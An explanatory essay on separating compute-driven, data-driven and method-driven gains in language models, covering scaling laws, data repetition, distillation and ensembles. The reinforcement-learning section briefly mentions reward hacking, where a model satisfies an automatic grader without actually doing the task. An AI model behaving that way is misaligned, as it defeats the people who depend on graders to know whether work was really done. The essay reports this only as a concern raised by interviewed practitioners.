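# Telling compute-driven from data-driven gains in language models: experiments and evidence

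## The question and the terms it needs

A large language model is a computer program that predicts text. Its developers train it by adjusting billions of internal numbers to improve its predictions. Successive generations have scored higher on tests of knowledge, mathematics, programming and office work. Between generations, developers usually use more computation for training, supply different text and practice problems, and revise the training procedure. Because they usually make several of these changes at once, a higher score doesn't show which change produced it. Researchers disagree about how much each change contributes, and some forecasts of AI progress and some plans for regulating it depend on the answer.

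Forecasters have commonly split progress into computation and "algorithmic progress", which covers whatever computation doesn't explain. In August 2025 the AI researcher Beren Millidge objected that much of this remainder comes from better data, aimed at what benchmarks (standard tests for models) measure. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, calls his the best argument it knows for this view. The evidence includes a shift in training text from raw web pages to heavily filtered and often synthetic text (text generated by another model). It also includes spending on data, with one supplier, Surge AI, having had revenue of over $1 billion.

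For example, Alibaba's Qwen3 and Meta's older Llama 2, two models with public weights, have nearly the same architecture, but Qwen3 scores far higher on benchmarks. Llama 2 was trained mostly on web pages, while Qwen3's training data also included large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, which are much closer to benchmark questions. But Qwen3 was also trained on more text, which takes more computation, so comparing the two models can't show whether the gain came from data or compute.

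The data view would also explain why training efficiency seems to have improved more than model design can account for. Epoch AI's best guess is that the training compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls about tenfold a year (80% interval: 2 to 50). GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so at tenfold a year the later set-up should be about a million times as efficient. The differences between the two designs don't seem large enough to explain that. Better data could, but Epoch AI is not sure that it does, because some estimates meant to exclude synthetic data and distillation (training one model on the outputs of another) still show very fast progress.

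Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, takes the data view further and argues that models get good at what they have a chance to practise. Reed cites the start-up Mechanize, which describes each of its training environments as a week's work by one engineer on a single observed failure. Reed finds no compelling evidence that such training yields more than piecemeal gains.

The main reply is that models also improve at things nobody trained them on, even though developers do look for valuable skills their models lack, build training material for them, add it to the next run and repeat the process. Anthropic's Claude, for example, got better at Pokémon without having trained on any Pokémon game, according to a notice on the public stream of its play, though outsiders can't tell what other games it was trained on. If practice on enough varied tasks makes the next task easier to learn, the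 range of untrained skills should widen with each generation, until models need only a few examples to learn a new task. It is hard for outsiders to check whether that range is growing, since the labs keep their training data private.

So the two sides expect different results. If Millidge is right, a model trained on newer data with no extra computation should show most of the improvement, and Millidge proposed an experiment along these lines. On Reed's version, the improvement should cluster around the skills the data targeted. Those who stress generalisation expect improvement in skills the data never covered, and more of it as models grow and their training becomes more varied. Both sides could be right, because where a gain comes from is a separate question from how far it spreads. A gain may come wholly from new data and still spread widely, and extra computation may improve only the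 skills the old data already taught. How far a gain spreads is also hard to discuss clearly, since people mean something different each time they say "generalization", as shash42 complains in *Does "generalization" generalize?*. Coping with a misspelled question is a weak form of generalisation, but the reply to Millidge needs a stronger form, in which a model gains a skill that nothing in training was meant to teach.

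### What depends on the answer

The cost of teaching models new jobs includes practice tasks and the computation to train on them. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI labs and the start-ups that supply them, and heard prices of $200 to $2,000 for one automatically graded task, and in rare cases $20,000. They also cite Mechanize's estimate of about $2,400 in computation per task during training. If an occupation needed 10,000 tasks, a number chosen purely for illustration, the tasks would cost $2 million to $20 million and the computation $24 million. A thousand occupations would then cost $26 billion to $44 billion. That is a lot of money, but not absurd next to the roughly $19 billion that Barber and Denain give as OpenAI's projected research compute bill for 2026. The total would be lower if skills carry over from one job to the next. Reed doubts that money is the real obstacle.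 Plenty of text describes how to negotiate or run a company, but hardly any of it records the steps as someone takes them, and Reed thinks developers will get such records only by putting models to work in those jobs.

The distinction also affects forecasts, because if new data has produced most of the gains, a shortage of it would slow progress even while computing power kept growing. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers what happens when models pass the level of the best human experts. Until then, developers can draw on skills that people already have, by paying for demonstrations or by building exercises out of existing software. Beyond that level, they must create better data than any that exists. Forethought expects this to slow progress without stopping it, because models can think for longer to produce better demonstrations, and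 setting a hard problem and checking the answer is easier than solving it. A partial precedent is 2025, when, by Forethought's account, the limited supply of good internet text held back progress but new techniques such as reinforcement learning compensated.

Several proposals for international agreements to limit computation rely on monitoring large computing clusters, on the assumption that a developer without one can't build a dangerous model. In *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) considered it very bad news for such plans that Anthropic had disclosed that its frontier models mostly used no more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. A commenter replied that the disclosure concerns most of the Claude models released in 2026, and that the strongest may well have used more. Low totals also don't show that data compensated for using less computation, because a better training method would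 have the same effect. Still, the more of the gain that comes from data, the more a developer can improve its models without exceeding a fixed limit on computation.

A limit could be based on something other than computation. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) discusses a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, for common limits based partly on how well a model predicts text. Such a measure could reflect better training data as well as more computation. It would miss whatever a model learns through reinforcement learning, which comes after the model is trained to predict text.

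### How developers build a language model

Software first cuts text into tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. The model takes a sequence of tokens and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Its parameters, which are adjustable numbers, determine those probabilities. A new model's parameters are random, so its predictions are useless.

In pretraining, the model is trained on trillions of tokens of text, mostly from the web, books and code. At each position the model predicts the next token, and the training program adjusts the parameters to make the token that actually follows a little more probable. The pretraining loss measures the average error of these predictions as the mean of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss. With natural logarithms, a loss of 2 means a perplexity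 of about 7.4, roughly the uncertainty of choosing among seven equally likely tokens. Pretraining produces the base model, which can continue almost any text but hasn't yet learned to behave as an assistant.

Many developers add mid-training, a late stage in which the model continues to predict text, but on selected data with a large share of mathematics, code and worked solutions. The boundary between mid-training and pretraining is blurry, and so is the boundary between mid-training and the reinforcement learning that follows. Barber and Denain report that mid-training data now includes successful attempts from reinforcement learning.

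In reinforcement learning (RL), the model instead tries to solve problems the developer gives it, often by writing out its reasoning and using tools. A grader, usually automatic, scores each attempt, and the training program then makes the behaviour in high-scoring attempts more likely. A complete attempt is called a rollout. An RL task consists of the problem, its setting (often called an environment) and the grader. In one common type of task, the setting is a software project with some failing tests. The model must repair the fault, and the grader runs the tests. Other settings imitate a travel site or a spreadsheet program.

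In widely used versions of the method, the program compares several rollouts on the same task, so the model learns nothing from a task if every rollout succeeds or every rollout fails. Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted at least one success in 64 or 128 rollouts, and one suggested retiring a task once the model solves it about 70% of the time. Whether a task is suitable therefore depends on the model as well as the problem, and a stock of tasks becomes less useful as the model improves. The interviewees worried even more about reward hacking, in which the model finds a way to satisfy the grader without doing the job. People must also construct most RL tasks from scratch, whereas pretraining had the whole internet to draw on, according to SemiAnalysis, a newsletter on the chip and AI industries.

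A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, which developers use to compare models. It can be identical in form to a set of RL tasks, differing only in whether the model trained on it, and suppliers sell the same environments for both purposes.

### Counting computation

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training, in units called FLOP (floating-point operations). For pretraining a simple approximation serves:

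C ≈ 6ND

Here N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens the model processes. To make a prediction, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token, which gives 2ND operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many, 4ND, for a total of 6ND. A model of 100 billion parameters that processes 10 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Some models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for those N counts only the active parameters. RL compute must be counted separately, because the model has to generate its rollouts, at roughly 2N operations per token, before it can learn from them.

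A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts loss or a test score from parameters, tokens or compute. Researchers train a series of small models, fit a curve to the results and extend it to larger models they haven't yet trained. Kaplan says loss is useful in this way, for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. The curve depends on the data and method used, so training the same series on a different mixture of text may shift it or change its slope.

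### Two training runs that usually never happen

Write S(C, T, M) for the score of a model built with training compute C, a stock T of externally supplied text and tasks, and a training method M. Method here means everything that is neither compute nor data: the architecture, the optimiser (the rule for adjusting parameters), the schedule and the learning algorithm. The old model scores S(C₀, T₀, M₀) and the new one S(C₁, T₁, M₁). Then:

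compute-driven gain = S(C₁, T₀, M₀) − S(C₀, T₀, M₀)

data-driven gain = S(C₀, T₁, M₀) − S(C₀, T₀, M₀)

The compute-driven gain is the improvement the developer would have obtained by spending the new compute budget on the old text and tasks. The data-driven gain is the improvement from using the new text and tasks on the old budget. Changing only the method, M, gives the method-driven gain. Hardly anyone runs these intermediate models at full size, so the question stays open. The three gains also need not add up to the total, since new data may help a bigger model more.

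T, the stock of data the developer has, is easily confused with D, the number of tokens the model processes, counting repeats. With T fixed, extra compute can go into a larger model, more passes over the same text, or data that the first run did not use. In RL, it can go into more rollouts on the same tasks. With C fixed, a model of unchanged size can process only C/(6N) tokens, so new material has to replace old.

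Researchers often convert an improvement into a compute multiplier, which is how many times more compute the old set-up would need to match the new one. If a model trained on new data with 10²⁴ FLOP does as well as one trained on the old data with 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the multiplier is 3. This is useful because it puts data, method and compute on one scale, but the multiplier is infinite or meaningless when the old set-up could never match the new one. For example, a model trained on text with no Hungarian will not learn to translate from Hungarian, however much compute it gets.

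### Five things "new data" can mean

Forethought, crediting the researcher Herbie Bradley, sorts data shortages into quantity, quality and coverage, which correspond to three kinds of new text. More text of the same kind, such as another billion ordinary web pages, helps mainly when training has used up the existing text. Otherwise, at fixed compute, it replaces one sample of the web with another, and the data-driven gain should be close to zero.

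Better filtering raises the average quality of the training text without changing the skills it covers. The developer removes spam and broken pages, or favours careful explanations over careless ones. The old text contained the same useful material in diluted form, so training on it with more compute might have produced the same result. It therefore makes sense to express the gain from filtering as a compute multiplier.

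Text on new subjects adds knowledge or skills that the earlier data lacked. A new subject may be narrow. Forethought gives the example of recordings that show an expert building a financial model in Excel step by step, where the earlier data held only finished spreadsheets.

Text aimed at the test follows the topics and format of a particular benchmark. People can produce it without seeing the questions, and shash42 argues that a description of what a benchmark covers is now enough to do so. It therefore differs from contamination, where the training data contains the test questions or close variants of them, and is harder to detect. Millidge's argument relies heavily on this kind of data. It is also the kind for which a rising score is the weakest evidence of improvement on other work, although a well-chosen benchmark may measure something people want done, in which case training for the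 benchmark is also training for that task.

New RL tasks give a model problems to attempt rather than text to read. The same three distinctions can apply to them: more coding tasks at the same difficulty add quantity, harder ones add quality by Forethought's reckoning, and tasks from an unfamiliar occupation add coverage. How much training on a task improves other abilities seems to vary by field. One founder told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks are easy to create but transfer less well to other abilities, and Forethought judges that generalisation from RL is still fairly limited.

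## How to divide a gain between compute and data when they interact

A graph makes the compute multiplier precise. The horizontal axis shows training compute on a logarithmic scale, so each equal step to the right means ten times as much. The vertical axis shows the benchmark score. Models of increasing size trained on the old data trace one rising curve, and models trained on the new data trace a higher one. A horizontal line at some chosen score crosses the old curve at compute C₁ and the new curve at C₂, and

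compute multiplier = C₁ / C₂

On this scale the multiplier is the horizontal gap between the curves. Patel and Han (2026), in *pretraining progress is mostly data*, read multipliers off measured curves. They chose a score that the old set-up had reached, found the smallest budget at which the new one matched it, and calculated the ratio of the two budgets. They had to extrapolate for two of their set-ups, which adds error.

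If the new curve is the old one moved to the left, a single number describes the improvement at every scale. Researchers multiply the actual budget by this number to get the "effective compute", as Epoch AI explains. But the curves often have different slopes, and then the number varies with scale.

### Multipliers that change with scale

The clearest measured interaction is between compute and methods rather than compute and data, but it has the same form. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, compared the Transformer, the design behind current language models, with the LSTM, an older design. They trained both on the same web text, at sizes below 30 million parameters, and estimated the floor below which no model can reduce the loss. To get within 3.4 of that floor, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer, and to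 get within 2.5, it needed 29 times as much.

The reason is visible in the fitted scaling laws. Each has the form L − E = A·C^(−α), where L is the loss, E the floor, and A and α are constants for that set-up. Setting the two losses equal and solving for the ratio of compute gives

C₁ / C₂ = (A₁/A₂)^(1/α₂) × C₁^(1 − α₁/α₂)

When the exponents α₁ and α₂ are equal, the last factor is 1 and the multiplier is constant. Gundlach and colleagues fitted exponents of 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the Transformer, so the multiplier nearly doubles with every tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute. Extrapolating this trend far beyond the experiments is risky. They estimated the whole gain since the LSTM, including other innovations, at 3,360× for 2023 compute budgets. If the gap between the exponents were 25% smaller or larger, that estimate could be anywhere from 485× to 35,860×, even if the curve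 still matched the losses they measured at 10¹⁶ FLOP.

Davidson (2026) notes in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that some innovations help only in large training runs and have no benefit, or even do harm, in small ones. Small experiments can therefore miss an important change.

The gain from better data could instead shrink as models grow. Patel and Han measured a multiplier of 12.0 for data, against 3.7 for method, but only in runs of up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and they suspect that the data multiplier is smaller for larger models. A small model has little capacity, so the choice of training text matters a great deal. A large model has capacity to spare for mediocre text, and strict filtering may leave so little text that the model has to be trained on it dozens of times. This argument applies to filtering, but text that teaches a difficult new skill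 might help large models more, if small ones can't learn the skill at all.

The multiplier also depends on the target score. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) estimated that the training compute an image classifier needed to reach 60% accuracy halved every 7.7 months, while the compute needed to reach 88% halved in under three weeks. The accuracy of older designs levels off, so matching a very high score with them takes an enormous amount of compute or is impossible. A benchmark full of questions that the old data barely covered will therefore make the gain look as if it came almost entirely from new data, while an easy benchmark will make compute look more important.

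The rate of progress also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues considered a series of increasingly large Transformers that use only some of their parameters for each token. The multiplier for these models grows by about 63% a year relative to the LSTM, but stays at 2 relative to an ordinary Transformer. The 63% growth comes entirely from growing budgets, since the example includes no new inventions after the start.

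When changes interact, multiplying their separately measured gains doesn't reliably give the combined gain. Gundlach and colleagues measured each change between the LSTM and a modern Transformer separately, and the product of the multipliers was 21.7, but the measured multiplier for all the changes together was 7.9. They suggest that the parts of a modern system depend on one another, so removing one part does more damage than lacking it did in the older system. Patel and Han's figures show the same pattern. The product of their data and method multipliers is about 44, but their joint measurement works out to about 15.

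### Splitting the points

A multiplier doesn't divide an actual improvement between compute and data. Suppose a developer increases compute and changes the data at once, with the method fixed, and someone takes the trouble to train the two models in between. These scores are invented:

| | Old compute | New compute |
|---|---|---|
| Old data | 40 | 50 |
| New data | 55 | 75 |

The score rises from 40 to 75, a total gain of 35 points. More compute alone adds 10 points and new data alone adds 15, so the other 10 appear only when the developer changes both. Counting compute first gives compute 10 points (40 to 50) and data 25 (50 to 75). Counting data first gives data 15 points (40 to 55) and compute 20 (55 to 75). Both splits are valid and use the same four scores, but data's share is two and a half times compute's in the first and smaller than compute's in the second.

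The Shapley value, a method from game theory for sharing out a joint payoff, takes the average over all possible orders. Here there are two:

compute: (10 + 20) / 2 = 15

data: (25 + 15) / 2 = 20

The shares add up to 35 points, and each share includes half of the 10 points that come from the interaction between compute and data. With three factors, there are six orders to average.

Erdil and Besiroglu used this method in 2022 to explain a decade of progress on ImageNet, a standard test in which a program labels photographs. They collected results for roughly a hundred image classifiers and fitted a formula that predicts accuracy from training compute, the number of training images and the year, which stood in for better algorithms. They then used the formula to predict accuracy for the combinations nobody had trained, such as a 2012 algorithm with a much later compute budget.

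A study published by Epoch AI attributed 44% of the improvement between AlexNet, the classifier that started the period, and the later ViT-H/14 to compute, 44% to algorithms and 12% to data. Between ResNeXt-101 and BiT-L, the shares were 50%, 25% and 25%, in the same order. Epoch AI summarises the results as roughly 45% compute, 45% algorithms and 10% data.

That 10% is not evidence against Millidge's view, because "data" in the formula means only the number of images. If researchers also got better at choosing images over the years, the formula would have counted that improvement under algorithms.

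Part of an interaction can come from the test's scoring scale, because a percentage point may be harder to gain near the top than in the middle. Erdil and Besiroglu checked for this by repeating the calculation in log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)) for an accuracy p, which stretches out the ends of the scale, and the shares barely changed. In the invented example, compute's share is also about 43% on either scale.

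A bigger drawback of averaging is that very different situations can produce the same shares. Suppose compute alone had raised the score from 40 to 55, data alone to 60, and both to 75. The Shapley values would again be 15 for compute and 20 for data, although these gains add up with no interaction. They would also be the same if new data alone had done nothing and more compute alone had lowered the score to 35. A developer who can't get more compute would want to know which case applies, because the new data alone would bring the score to 55 in the original example, 60 in the additive one and 40 in the last.

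The shares also depend on how the factors are grouped. If more compute, new text and a new method produce a gain only when all three are present, each gets a third of the credit. Forecasters often merge text and method into "software", which raises compute's share to a half even though the gain is the same. The four scores in the table are therefore more informative than any pair of shares calculated from them.

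### Data made with compute

The table treats compute and data as separate inputs, but developers use compute to make some of their data, including synthetic text, rollouts and the outputs used for distillation. In distillation, a student model trains on the outputs of a teacher model. In one common form, the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, instead of learning only from the token that actually came next.

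There are at least three ways to attribute a gain from training material that was itself made with compute. One can count the material as data, like any other text. One can count the compute used to make it. Or one can count as data only what came from outside the system, such as human writing, new problems and graders' judgements, and attribute the rest to compute.

DistilBERT, a small model distilled from Google's early language model BERT, shows how much the choice matters. According to Epoch AI, it kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the training compute. If BERT's training took 100 units of compute, DistilBERT's took 3.

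If BERT's outputs count as data, the student's improvement over a small model trained on ordinary text with 3 units of compute is data-driven. The improvement looks huge, because the student gets almost BERT's ability with about a thirty-third of the compute. The true multiplier must be lower than 33, since BERT itself presumably reached 97% of its final ability before the end of its training. If the compute behind BERT's outputs also counts, the total is 103 units for a model slightly worse than BERT, and the saving disappears. The saving returns if BERT has other uses. For example, if BERT's 100 units are divided among twenty students, each student's share is 5 units and its total is 8.

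If only outside information counts as data, whether a gain from distillation is compute-driven or data-driven depends on the teacher's training data. A student that learns from its teacher about text both were trained on receives no new outside information, so the gain is compute-driven, and the developer used that compute to train the teacher. A start-up that distils a rival's model, however, obtains through the model's answers some of the content of private text, paid demonstrations and practice tasks that it never had. Much of its gain would be data-driven under this rule, but compute-driven if one counted only the computation behind the answers.

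In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) show that whether distillation beats ordinary pretraining can depend on whether the teacher's training compute is counted. They trained teachers and students of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters. When a suitable teacher already existed, or would serve many students, distillation produced a better student for the same compute, up to a limit that rose with the student's size. When the developer had to train a teacher for only one student, ordinary pretraining was the better use of compute. Distillation's advantage disappeared with enough data or compute, so its multiplier also changes with scale.

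Their results also show why it isn't enough to add the teacher's compute to the student's. Beyond a certain point, a better teacher produced a worse student, because the student could no longer imitate it well. Extra compute used on the teacher can therefore hurt the student, even when the same amount used on the student would have helped. Each teacher and its student had also trained on different parts of the same web collection, so the teacher did pass on some outside information, though of a kind the student already had.

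Rollouts in reinforcement learning raise the same problem. Suppose a developer has 10,000 programming tasks and doubles the number of attempts at each. The model now learns from twice as much text, so the gain is data-driven if rollouts count as data. But generating that text took compute, and the tasks and graders haven't changed, so the gain is compute-driven under both of the other rules. Running an automatic grader more often adds only computation, because the grader is a fixed program, whereas a person who judges every new attempt adds outside information each time.

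Because T is defined as externally supplied text and tasks, extra rollouts on old tasks count as compute. Anthropic seems to count them this way too, since backslashN reports a clarification that the company's disclosed totals include reinforcement learning. For a legal limit on training compute, it would matter just as much whether the total includes the compute used by teacher models and to generate synthetic text. If it doesn't, a developer can stay under the limit by moving computation into an earlier model.

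Synthetic text is harder to classify as compute or data. When a model rewrites web pages as multiple-choice questions, the facts come from the old pages and the rewriting is computation. Only the instruction comes from outside, and it may be a single page describing the kind of question a benchmark contains. That page adds almost no tokens, but it may be what raises the score. Someone who measures data by counting tokens of outside information will therefore find very little data behind gains that Millidge attributes to data.

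### Whether computation can add information

Under the data processing inequality, a standard theorem of information theory, processing a data set cannot increase the information it carries about the world. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) presents AlphaZero as a difficult case for anyone using this theorem to argue against synthetic data. AlphaZero learned board games by playing against itself, without any human games. A short program can express the rules of chess and the learning algorithm, but the trained network contains megabytes of information about openings, tactics and the value of pieces, and plays better than any person.

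The theorem is correct, but it doesn't account for the computation needed to work things out. A learner with unlimited computation could derive the best move in every chess position from the rules alone, but a real learner can't, so it can learn from a record of good play.

Finzi and colleagues turn this into a measure. Take all programs that can assign probabilities to a data set X within a time limit t, and choose the program P for which

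|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

is smallest. The first term is the length of the program in bits. The second is the average number of bits it then takes to record the data with the program's help. They call the length of the winning program the epiplexity of the data, meaning the amount of structure that a learner with that time limit can extract. The second term is whatever still looks random to such a learner. For a rough estimate, one can train a network on the data and take the area between its loss curve and its final loss. A loss that falls a long way over a long time indicates a lot of structure.

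Finzi and colleagues tested the idea on cellular automata, in which a fixed rule repeatedly updates a row of cells, each 0 or 1. The rule sets each cell's next state from its current state and those of its two neighbours. They started from random rows of 64 cells, applied a rule 48 times, and trained language models to predict the last row from the first. With rule 15, the models soon predicted the last row perfectly. With rule 30, they made no progress, because they could not distinguish its output from random bits. With rule 54, the loss kept falling during training, and the models learned a good deal of structure.

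Almost identical programs generated all three data sets, using the same amount of compute. Neither that compute nor the information supplied from outside would have predicted which data sets a model could learn from. The accounting rules can therefore determine where to count the compute used to generate synthetic text, but finding out how useful the text is requires a training run. Even high epiplexity does not guarantee a better score, since Finzi and colleagues stress that it measures how much structure a model absorbs, not whether a particular task needs that structure.

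## What more compute achieves on a fixed stock of text

The most direct way to measure a compute-driven gain in pretraining is to keep the training text fixed, use more compute to train a larger model or train for more epochs (complete passes over the text), and see how far the loss falls. Researchers measure the loss on held-out text, which resembles the training text but is not used in training.

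### The Chinchilla formula

The best-known formula for pretraining loss dates from 2022, when Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models of 70 million to 16 billion parameters and fitted

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is again the lowest achievable loss, which is above zero because no model can predict text perfectly. The second term is the loss added by having only N parameters, and the third is the loss added by training on only D tokens. The formula assumes that the model sees each token once, so D measures both the amount of text and the number of training steps. The formula therefore can't separate their effects.

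Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion. They tested this with Chinchilla, a model of 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, about 20 per parameter. It scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects. Gopher, an earlier model with four times the parameters and a quarter of the tokens, scored 60.0% with about the same compute. Both models were trained on text from the same collection, so neither more compute nor a new source of text explains the gain.

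The published coefficients (E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28) were slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) found in *Chinchilla Scaling* that the fitting program had stopped too early and that rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 added more error. They read 240 data points off one of the original graphs and obtained E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658.

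Take a model of 5 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, which needs about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP. The two sets of coefficients give these losses:

| | Published coefficients | Re-fit |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2.24 | 2.22 |
| Ten times the compute, all on parameters | 2.13 | 2.11 |
| Ten times the compute, all on new tokens | 2.07 | 2.11 |
| Unlimited parameters, same 100 billion tokens | 2.03 | 2.01 |

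New text looks like the better use of the money with the published coefficients, but the two options come out equal with the corrected ones. With either set, enlarging a model that is trained once on the same text can bring only a limited improvement, and the first tenfold increase in parameters brings more than half of it.

The formula is better at dividing a compute budget between parameters and tokens than at predicting the resulting loss. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) varied the original analysis in several ways and confirmed its recommended balance. But *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fitted the formula to small training runs and found that its predictions got worse for larger runs, which used up to fifty times as much compute.

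### Reading the same text again

Repeating text lets a model train for more steps without seeing anything new. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) trained more than 400 models of up to 9 billion parameters to measure how fast repeated tokens lose their value. A model of 8.7 billion parameters that made four passes over 44 billion tokens finished with a loss only 0.5% higher than an identical model that made a single pass over 178 billion.

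To describe such results, they replaced D in the Chinchilla formula with an effective number of tokens:

D′ = U + U·R\*·(1 − e^(−R/R\*))

Here U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of repeats (epochs after the first), and R\* is a constant estimated at 15.4. While R is small, a repeated token is worth almost as much as a new one. Four epochs are worth 3.7 epochs of new text, and sixteen are worth 10.6. D′, the equivalent amount of new text, never exceeds 16.4 times U, however many epochs are run. A similar formula, with a constant of 5.3, discounts parameters beyond the number optimal for a single pass over the text. This suggests that extra parameters lose value sooner than extra epochs.

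Suppose the tenfold compute budget is used to train the 5-billion-parameter model for ten passes over the same 100 billion tokens. By Muennighoff and colleagues' formula, with their own coefficients, this would achieve about 93% of the loss reduction that ten times as much new text would have brought. In this range, most of the apparent benefit of more data therefore comes from more training.

With very little text, the gain from more compute can be very large. Under the Chinchilla approach, a model for 100 million tokens, roughly what remains of one public web collection in Basque or Slovenian after filtering, would have about 7 million parameters and train for one pass. Muennighoff and colleagues cut the loss by more than half with larger models and more passes, using about 7,000 times as much compute.

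### When repetition starts to hurt

Training for too many epochs on the same text can make a model overfit. It starts to memorise details that don't recur elsewhere, and its loss on held-out text rises. The effective-token formula doesn't account for this, because under it extra epochs eventually stop helping but never do harm. Muennighoff and colleagues observed overfitting, and excluded the runs they identified as overfitted from their fit.

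Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, therefore kept the Chinchilla formula, counted every repeated token in full and added a separate penalty. In its simplest form the penalty is

P·R·N/U

where P is a fitted constant. It grows with the number of repeats and with the size of the model relative to the text. They tested the advice that follows from a fuller version of the formula by training the models that it and its rivals recommended. With 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, the older repetition formula called for 950 million parameters and seven epochs, and reached a perplexity of 19.3. Theirs called for 2.2 billion parameters and three epochs, and reached 17.7.

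Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, avoided relying on a formula for the value of a repeat. For each model size they trained a series of models for one epoch on increasing amounts of new text, and then looked up how much new text would have given the same loss as a repeated run. A token in the second epoch was worth 0.87 to 1.02 of a new one. Later epochs were worth less, and the average value of repeated tokens fell to one half at about

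2.7 × (D/N)^0.24

epochs, where D includes the repeats. For the 5-billion-parameter model on ten passes, D/N is 200 and the formula gives 9.6 epochs. Its repeated tokens would thus be worth about half as much as new ones, against three-quarters by Muennighoff and colleagues' estimate. Even so, it would still get about four-fifths of the benefit of new text. This is an extrapolation, since the largest model behind Chai and Xiong's formula had 361 million parameters.

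Their results also imply a limit on how much extra compute can improve a model trained on a fixed text. For 500 million unique tokens, the lowest loss they predict comes at 164 million parameters and 5.3 epochs. Beyond that point, any use of more compute within the range they studied makes the model worse. Reaching that point takes only about 40 times the compute that is optimal under their fit for a single pass. Training on one part of the text several times before moving to the next also gave a much higher loss than cycling through the whole text.

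However, Chai and Xiong used one training recipe throughout, so their limit may depend on the recipe as well as the text. Lovelace and colleagues found that much stronger weight decay reduced their overfitting penalty by about 70%. Weight decay shrinks every parameter slightly towards zero at each training step, which makes it harder for the model to memorise individual passages.

### Pretraining with unlimited compute

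In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) looked for the lowest loss they could reach on 200 million tokens of web text with unlimited compute. They first tried the standard recipe, choosing the best number of epochs for each model size. The loss soon stopped improving, with a 1.4-billion-parameter model doing worse than a 600-million-parameter one. The best loss was about 3.75.

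They then tuned weight decay along with the learning rate (the size of each training step) and the number of epochs. The largest models did best with a weight decay of 3.2, compared with the usual 0.1. With these settings, larger models were always better, and the loss closely followed 0.05/N^1.02 + 3.43, where N is the number of parameters in billions. By this formula, an infinitely large model would reach a loss of 3.43.

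Ensembles reached an even lower loss. An ensemble is a group of models trained separately on the same text, each with a different random start and reading order, whose predictions the developer averages. An ensemble of three 300-million-parameter models reached a lower loss than the 3.43 predicted for a single model of unlimited size. One theory is that a single model tends to learn some of the useful patterns in the text and miss others, and that different models learn different ones. The members that worked best in a large ensemble were trained with less weight decay and for more epochs than the best single model, so each was more overfitted. Kim and colleagues estimated a loss of 3.17 for an ensemble with an unlimited number of models, each of unlimited size.

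The standard recipe would need 2.29 times as much text to match the loss of the single regularised model, and 5.17 times as much to match the ensembles. Both figures are for models of infinite size, and the second involves extrapolating twice. The best ensemble actually trained, five models of 1.4 billion parameters each, reached the loss that the standard recipe would reach with 3.75 times the data.

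That 3.75-fold saving in data took roughly 45 times the compute, if each member of the ensemble made the 16 passes that the tuning rule suggests. The ensemble would then have used roughly 1.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, compared with about 3 × 10¹⁸ for a model of 600 million parameters making four passes, which is about the best the standard recipe could do. The gain also isn't purely compute-driven, because the extra compute would have been useless or harmful without the change of method.

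Running an ensemble also takes more compute than running a single model, because every member has to process every token. Kim and colleagues distilled an ensemble of eight 300-million-parameter models into a single 300-million-parameter model, which they trained on a mixture of the original text and text generated by the ensemble. The student reached a loss of 3.36, compared with 3.32 for the ensemble and 3.57 for the best single model trained directly, so it kept 83% of the ensemble's gain. Even a student that learned from a single teacher of its own size outperformed the teacher. The synthetic text added no outside information, so these gains came from extra computation.

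Repeating the main experiments with up to 1.6 billion tokens gave about the same savings at every dataset size. The fitted curves suggest that the savings would stay about the same with more text, though the largest training sets today are thousands of times bigger.

### A contest, and the case of diffusion models

In 2026 the research group qlabs turned this into a contest, *NanoGPT Slowrun*, in which entrants try to reach the lowest loss using 100 million tokens of web text. Three of the four tracks allow between 15 minutes and two hours on one machine with eight H100 chips, and the fourth has almost no limit on hardware or time. According to qlabs, the starting entry takes about 47 minutes, costs about $12 and reaches a loss of 3.402. By March 2026 an ensemble with 18 billion parameters in total had matched a standard model trained on a billion tokens, a tenfold saving in data. That saving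 isn't directly comparable with Kim and colleagues' figures, because they tuned their baseline with some care.

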